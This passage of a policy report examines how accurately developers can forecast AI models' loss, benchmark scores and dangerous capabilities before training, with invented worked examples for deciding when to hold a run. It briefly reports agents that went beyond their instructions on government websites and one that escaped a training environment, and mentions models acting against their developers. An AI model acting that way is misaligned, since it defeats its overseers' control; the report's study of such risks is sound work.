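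Scaling laws predict loss best, so a company could estimate from small runs whether a planned model would cross a limit set in perplexity. It could not do this nearly as well for a limit on cyberattack capability. But perplexity would miss some of the most important gains. Post-training and longer reasoning, the source of o1-mini's strength, need not make a model better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

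OpenAI partly allowed for this by suggesting that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It did not propose a value for that threshold, say who would check that companies comply, or specify a penalty for those that do not. Amodei's outline would let a government agency block a run, but it does not set a threshold either.

OpenAI's September pause was only partly similar to Anthropic's delay, though Deutscher likened the two. OpenAI stopped work on models it was already training because existing agents had misbehaved. Condon reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, while OpenAI's November statement links it to an agent that had escaped a training environment. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards"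 and expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

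## How accurate forecasts made before training are

A regulator or developer needs to know how wrong a forecast might be before stopping a training run because of it. Researchers have measured forecast error well for training loss and fairly well for benchmark scores. Few people have published scorable forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and forecasts of real-world harm are even harder to check.

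### How much accuracy a rule needs

Suppose a developer forecasts that a planned model will score 70 out of 100 on a test of dangerous ability, and that a score above 85 would cross its capability threshold. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance of crossing the threshold is

P = 1 − Φ((85 − 70) / σ)

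Here σ is the standard error, the typical size of a miss, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre. If σ is 5, the threshold is three standard errors above the forecast, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.1%. If σ is 10, the threshold is 1.5 standard errors above the forecast and the chance is 6.7%. If σ is 15, it is one standard error above and the chance is 16%.

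Whether to hold the run also depends on the costs. Let H be the expected harm from a model that crosses the threshold without adequate safeguards, and D the cost of a delay long enough to prevent that harm. The delay is worthwhile if

P × H > D

With H at $5 billion and D at $100 million, the developer should hold the run if the chance of crossing is above 2%.

| Standard error | Chance of crossing | Expected harm | Hold the run? |
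|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.13% | $7 million | No |
| 10 points | 6.7% | $334 million | Yes |
| 15 points | 16% | $793 million | Yes |

The forecast is 70 in every row, so the right decision depends entirely on its accuracy. The case for the delay is weaker if it would prevent only part of the harm. With a standard error of 10, the delay has to prevent at least 30% of the harm to be worthwhile.

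The same reasoning gives the width of a safety buffer. The chance of crossing the threshold stays below 2% only if the forecast is more than about 2.05 standard errors below it. The buffer must be about 10 points wide if the standard error is 5 points, 21 if it is 10, and 31 if it is 15.

A wider buffer misses fewer dangerous models but delays more harmless ones. Suppose developers plan 100 runs and forecast each model's score with a standard error of 10. They expect 40 models to score 55, 30 to score 65, 20 to score 75 and 10 to score 85. On average, about nine of the 100 will cross the threshold.

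| Buffer | Runs held | Harmless runs held (false alarms) | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 points | 30 | 22 | 0.7 |
| 20 points | 60 | 51 | 0.05 |

Widening the buffer from zero to ten points catches about three more dangerous models and causes 17 more false alarms. Widening it to 20 points catches less than one more and causes another 29 false alarms. At the costs above, this second step is still barely worth taking, since it prevents $3.4 billion of expected harm and causes delays costing $3 billion. But 85% of the runs held back would then be harmless, and developers would probably press for a narrower buffer.

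A forecast can also be biased. Suppose a developer's forecasts have a standard error of 5 points but are 5 points too low on average. In the original example, the developer would calculate a 0.1% chance of crossing when the true chance is 2.3%, and would start a run that it should have held.

### Training loss

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss more accurately than anything else about it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. The company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, but without using any results from the run.

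In 2026 the developers of Marin, an open training project, tested a loss forecast more strictly by registering it in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run and needed 300 times less compute than the run, according to the Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page describing one of the models. The earlier example run is 1,200 times larger than Marin's, so forecasting it with the same ratio of compute would require trial runs of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

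*Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the loss of the seven largest Marin runs from the small ones. Marin's own forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats (the unit of loss), while a standard scaling law missed by 0.149. A statistical model that corrects the standard law reduced the average error to 0.009, though its error grew from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³. The researchers worked after the runs were complete, which gave them an advantage. The choice of method changed the error about sixteenfold, so an official who receives a loss forecast should ask how the developer made it.

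Forecasts also depend on how well the trial runs are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a developer that tunes its trial runs too little may fit a curve to noise. The researchers warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even when the runs are well tuned.

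Post-training is harder to forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and conventional forecasting tools could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, using 682 real runs. A perfect forecast scored 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scored 0. The best language model scored 0.66 on the loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, but the best score on reinforcement learning rewards was 0.43. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. All these forecasts used data from the first fifth of the run, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to start training.

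### Benchmark scores

To find out whether a planned model will write working programs, a developer has to get from compute or loss to a test score. OpenAI tried this with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve

−(average log of the pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. Before training finished, it registered predictions for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty. Its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and the others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group.

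However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because nobody can estimate a pass rate for problems that small models almost never solve. A new dangerous capability is likely to be hard to forecast for the same reason, since the trial models may show no sign of it.

Performance on many ordinary tasks is also hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in the setup could change the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a predictable curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

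*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result: accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. The two findings can both be right, because a law that holds for popular benchmarks under one training recipe may not hold for a wide range of tasks.

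The form of a test explains some of the irregularity. A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the right answer and to the particular wrong answers offered. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies those wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict. The Marin Community avoids part of the problem by first forecasting a smoother measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converting it into a score. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, its models' scores stay close to chance even while the underlying probabilities improve.

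Forecasts are also less accurate when the trial runs are much smaller than the planned run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a test on older models in which forecasts were useful if the trial models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With less than that, the errors grew and the fitted curves became unreliable. For the example run, a hundredth is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about seven hours on the same 100,000 chips. A frontier developer can easily do a few trial runs of that size.

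The most accurate forecasts are made during training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional scaling law. The network's inputs include a model's accuracy earlier in its training, so a developer cannot use it in this form before a run starts.

### Agent tasks

AI agents carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and many of the dangers that worry regulators come from this kind of work. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past benchmark results from 38 models. The best method used a model's release date to estimate a single score for general ability, then converted that into a benchmark score. Its typical error for the leading models was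 8.2 percentage points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from training compute gave an error of 11.9 points.

If these were the standard errors in the invented example, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 3% using the best method and 10% using the compute-based one. Both are above the 2% limit, so the developer should hold the run. The true errors for a planned run may be larger, because some of the tests looked only two months ahead and the benchmarks mostly consisted of questions and short tasks.

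In February 2025 the same researchers forecast the best agent scores for January 2026. A separate survey had asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes needed to check both sets of forecasts.

| Test | Best score when the survey began | Survey median | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
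|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were good overall, and its median was almost exactly right for two of the five tests. Pimpale and colleagues badly underestimated models' research ability, but for that test they had data only from simple agents. They had also warned that their method did not account for gains from letting models reason for longer.

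Both groups underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test, by 20 and 16 points. If a model forecast to score 70 were underestimated by 20 points, it would score 90, well over the hypothetical threshold. All these forecasts were about the best model from any developer on a given date. A developer forecasting its own model knows more about the planned training run, but also has to predict how that model will compare with the best.

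Forecasters can have almost nothing to extrapolate from when a benchmark is new. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. The gap of nearly 30 points is larger than any of the percentage errors in the table, so a forecast means little unless it specifies the tools and setup the model will have.

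### Dangerous capabilities

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. They gave a median chance of 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counted all three increases as having happened.

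The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For these three questions it is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but their answers show no sign of the skill they had at predicting benchmarks. Most of their error came from the biological and chemical rating. Many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons.

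Specialists made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which most participants did not expect a model to match a group of leading virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already could. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards around the median forecast would have released the model long before the safeguards were ready.

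Forecasters also depend on measurements that tend to be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations of AI risk lean toward underestimating the worst case. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right way to bring the ability out. A forecast based on low measurements will also be low, as in the invented example where a five-point bias changed the decision.

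Researchers have had more success with forecasts about models that already exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used small tests to predict when rare failures, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, would appear among up to a thousand times as many requests. A developer can use this method before a wide release, but not to decide whether to train the model.

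### Real-world harm

A dangerous capability leads to harm only if someone uses it and other obstacles don't stop them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including the virology result that o3 had already achieved.

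The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, which a government could weigh against the downsides of delaying a model. But nobody will be able to check the estimate soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would do little to show which figure was closer to the truth.

Controlled trials can test an intermediate step. Active Site, a research group, ran one to test whether access to language models helps novices with laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that 77 forecasters and specialists were asked to predict the results and to record beforehand how different results would change their risk estimates. This is a good design because forecasters can be scored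 within months and cannot reinterpret the result afterward.

Such trials are slow, however. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that they can take months while frontier models change from week to week. It proposes using earlier trials to estimate how benchmark scores translate into the extra harm that people could do with a model's help:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the extra harmful ability, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight fitted to past experiments. A developer could in principle insert the scores it expects from a planned model. The estimate would then combine the errors in those scores with the errors in the weights, and the weights might not hold for a model much stronger than those in the trials.

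People can also misjudge effects that are easy to measure. The survey's forecasters predicted most of the benchmark scores well, but their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

### Why warning signs can fail

Developers can look for a precursor to a dangerous capability, an easier ability that should appear first, instead of predicting the capability directly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this relies on two unproven assumptions: that measurable precursors exist and that testers will find them in time. Both work at MIRI, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

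This can fail if the tests are too far apart. As with the fourfold and sixfold intervals described earlier, the developer can be sure of a warning only if the gap in effective compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability is larger than the interval between tests. Nobody knows how large that gap is for an ability that no model has yet shown.

The precursor and the dangerous ability may also arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a third factor could cause both. For example, if a model learned to carry out long plans reliably, it might get better at simple hacking exercises and full attacks at the same time. In that case, more frequent testing would not give an earlier warning, because the precursor would not appear before the dangerous ability.

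A model can also become more dangerous without more pretraining. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one cybersecurity benchmark. When researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A forecast based on training compute would have been the same in both cases. Post-training can also make a model more capable without more pretraining, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes and o1-mini showed, and better algorithms can make the next model more capable for the same training compute.

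Barnett and Thiergart show how precursors could fail, but do not estimate how often they do. Experiments on small models give both sides some support. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes tests on 30 tiny language models that learned to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A particular internal component always formed before this ability appeared, and when it formed predicted when the ability would appear, typically about 15% of the training run in advance.

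When the researcher designed a language in which that component was useful for something else, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn the ability. The researcher removed the false alarms by combining the signal with an early sign in the model's behaviour, but this was possible only because the mechanism was already well understood. Nobody has a comparable account of how a frontier model becomes able to plan a cyberattack.

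Even a reliable precursor may leave little time. Across 80 of the small models, the signal typically appeared 84% of the way to the moment when the ability emerged. If this ratio held for the 28-day example run, an ability signaled on day 20 would emerge around day 24. Four days might be enough to stop the run, but not to build better security.

A precursor's failure is most serious when the model itself may act against its developer, because such a model could do damage during training or internal use, before anyone tests the finished version.

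### Wider margins, more tests and pooled forecasts

A wider safety margin protects against large errors of a known size. But if the standard error is 20 points, roughly the survey's miss on Cybench, keeping the hypothetical risk below 2% requires a margin of 41 points. Any model forecast to score above 44 would then trigger the alarm. A margin this wide is better suited to the reversible precautions that Heim and Koessler recommend than to decisions to stop a training run. The margin also fails if the dangerous ability appears abruptly, because a bell curve then describes the errors poorly.

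With frequent tests, each forecast doesn't have to reach as far ahead. Some tests can also reveal an ability before it would normally appear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes research by Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that when they trained small models further on a task, the ability emerged in less capable models. They used this to predict whether the ability would emerge in models with up to four times as much compute. Anthropic used to test its models after every fourfold increase in compute, so a method with this range could have forecast as far as the next test, but not as far as a run with ten times the compute of its predecessor.

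Pooling the forecasts of many experts reduces some errors. If n people each have a standard error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 25 forecasters each have a standard error of 15 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 10.8, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 10.6. In the invented example, the chance of crossing the threshold is then about 8%, so the developer would still have to hold the run.

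Experts read the same papers and see the same public test results, so their errors are probably correlated. The virologists' survey and the Cybench forecast both fit this explanation, since large groups were wrong in the same direction. Adding people with different information should improve forecasts more than adding people who follow the same sources.

### The forecaster's incentives

The developer usually makes the forecast, and it has better information than anyone else. Zhao and colleagues found that showing a forecaster related training runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%, and a developer has a large private collection of such runs. It also has a strong incentive to forecast loss accurately, because an error can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But it has an incentive to underestimate danger, because a low forecast may save it from a delay, expensive safeguards or questions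 from officials.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies disclose results even when these could attract scrutiny. Many people in the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for that reason, which Epoch AI suggests is partly why they underestimated the result. Companies published the scores anyway, and OpenAI raised its own risk ratings. However, those results were for finished models, whose abilities help to sell them. A company has less to gain from announcing that a model it has not yet trained may be dangerous.

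In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped others would do the same. Its posts about Astra, the first model it rated Critical, contain no such prediction. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model, but METR could not discuss them. The published record may make forecasting look more accurate than it is, because companies have little reason to publicise failed predictions.

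Even a published forecast can become impossible to score. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question could not be resolved. The forecasts that matter most for a decision are the hardest to check, because if a forecast leads a company to cancel or redesign a run, the model it describes will never exist.

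Frontier training runs are also too rare to show quickly whether a company's probabilities are right. Suppose a company gives each run a 5% chance of crossing a threshold when the true chance is 10%. At two runs a year, 20 runs would take ten years. The chance of two or more crossings in those 20 runs would be 61%, compared with 26% if the company's figure were correct.

Companies could produce evidence of forecast accuracy faster by forecasting many test scores for each run. Before training begins, they would record the exact tests, the tools the model may use and a range for each score, and give the forecast to an outside body. That body could check the forecast against the results after the run without publishing the details. The Marin project did much of this in public for its loss forecast. A good record on ordinary tests would not prove that a company can predict dangerous abilities,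 but a company whose models repeatedly scored above its forecast ranges would have a weak case for a narrow safety buffer.
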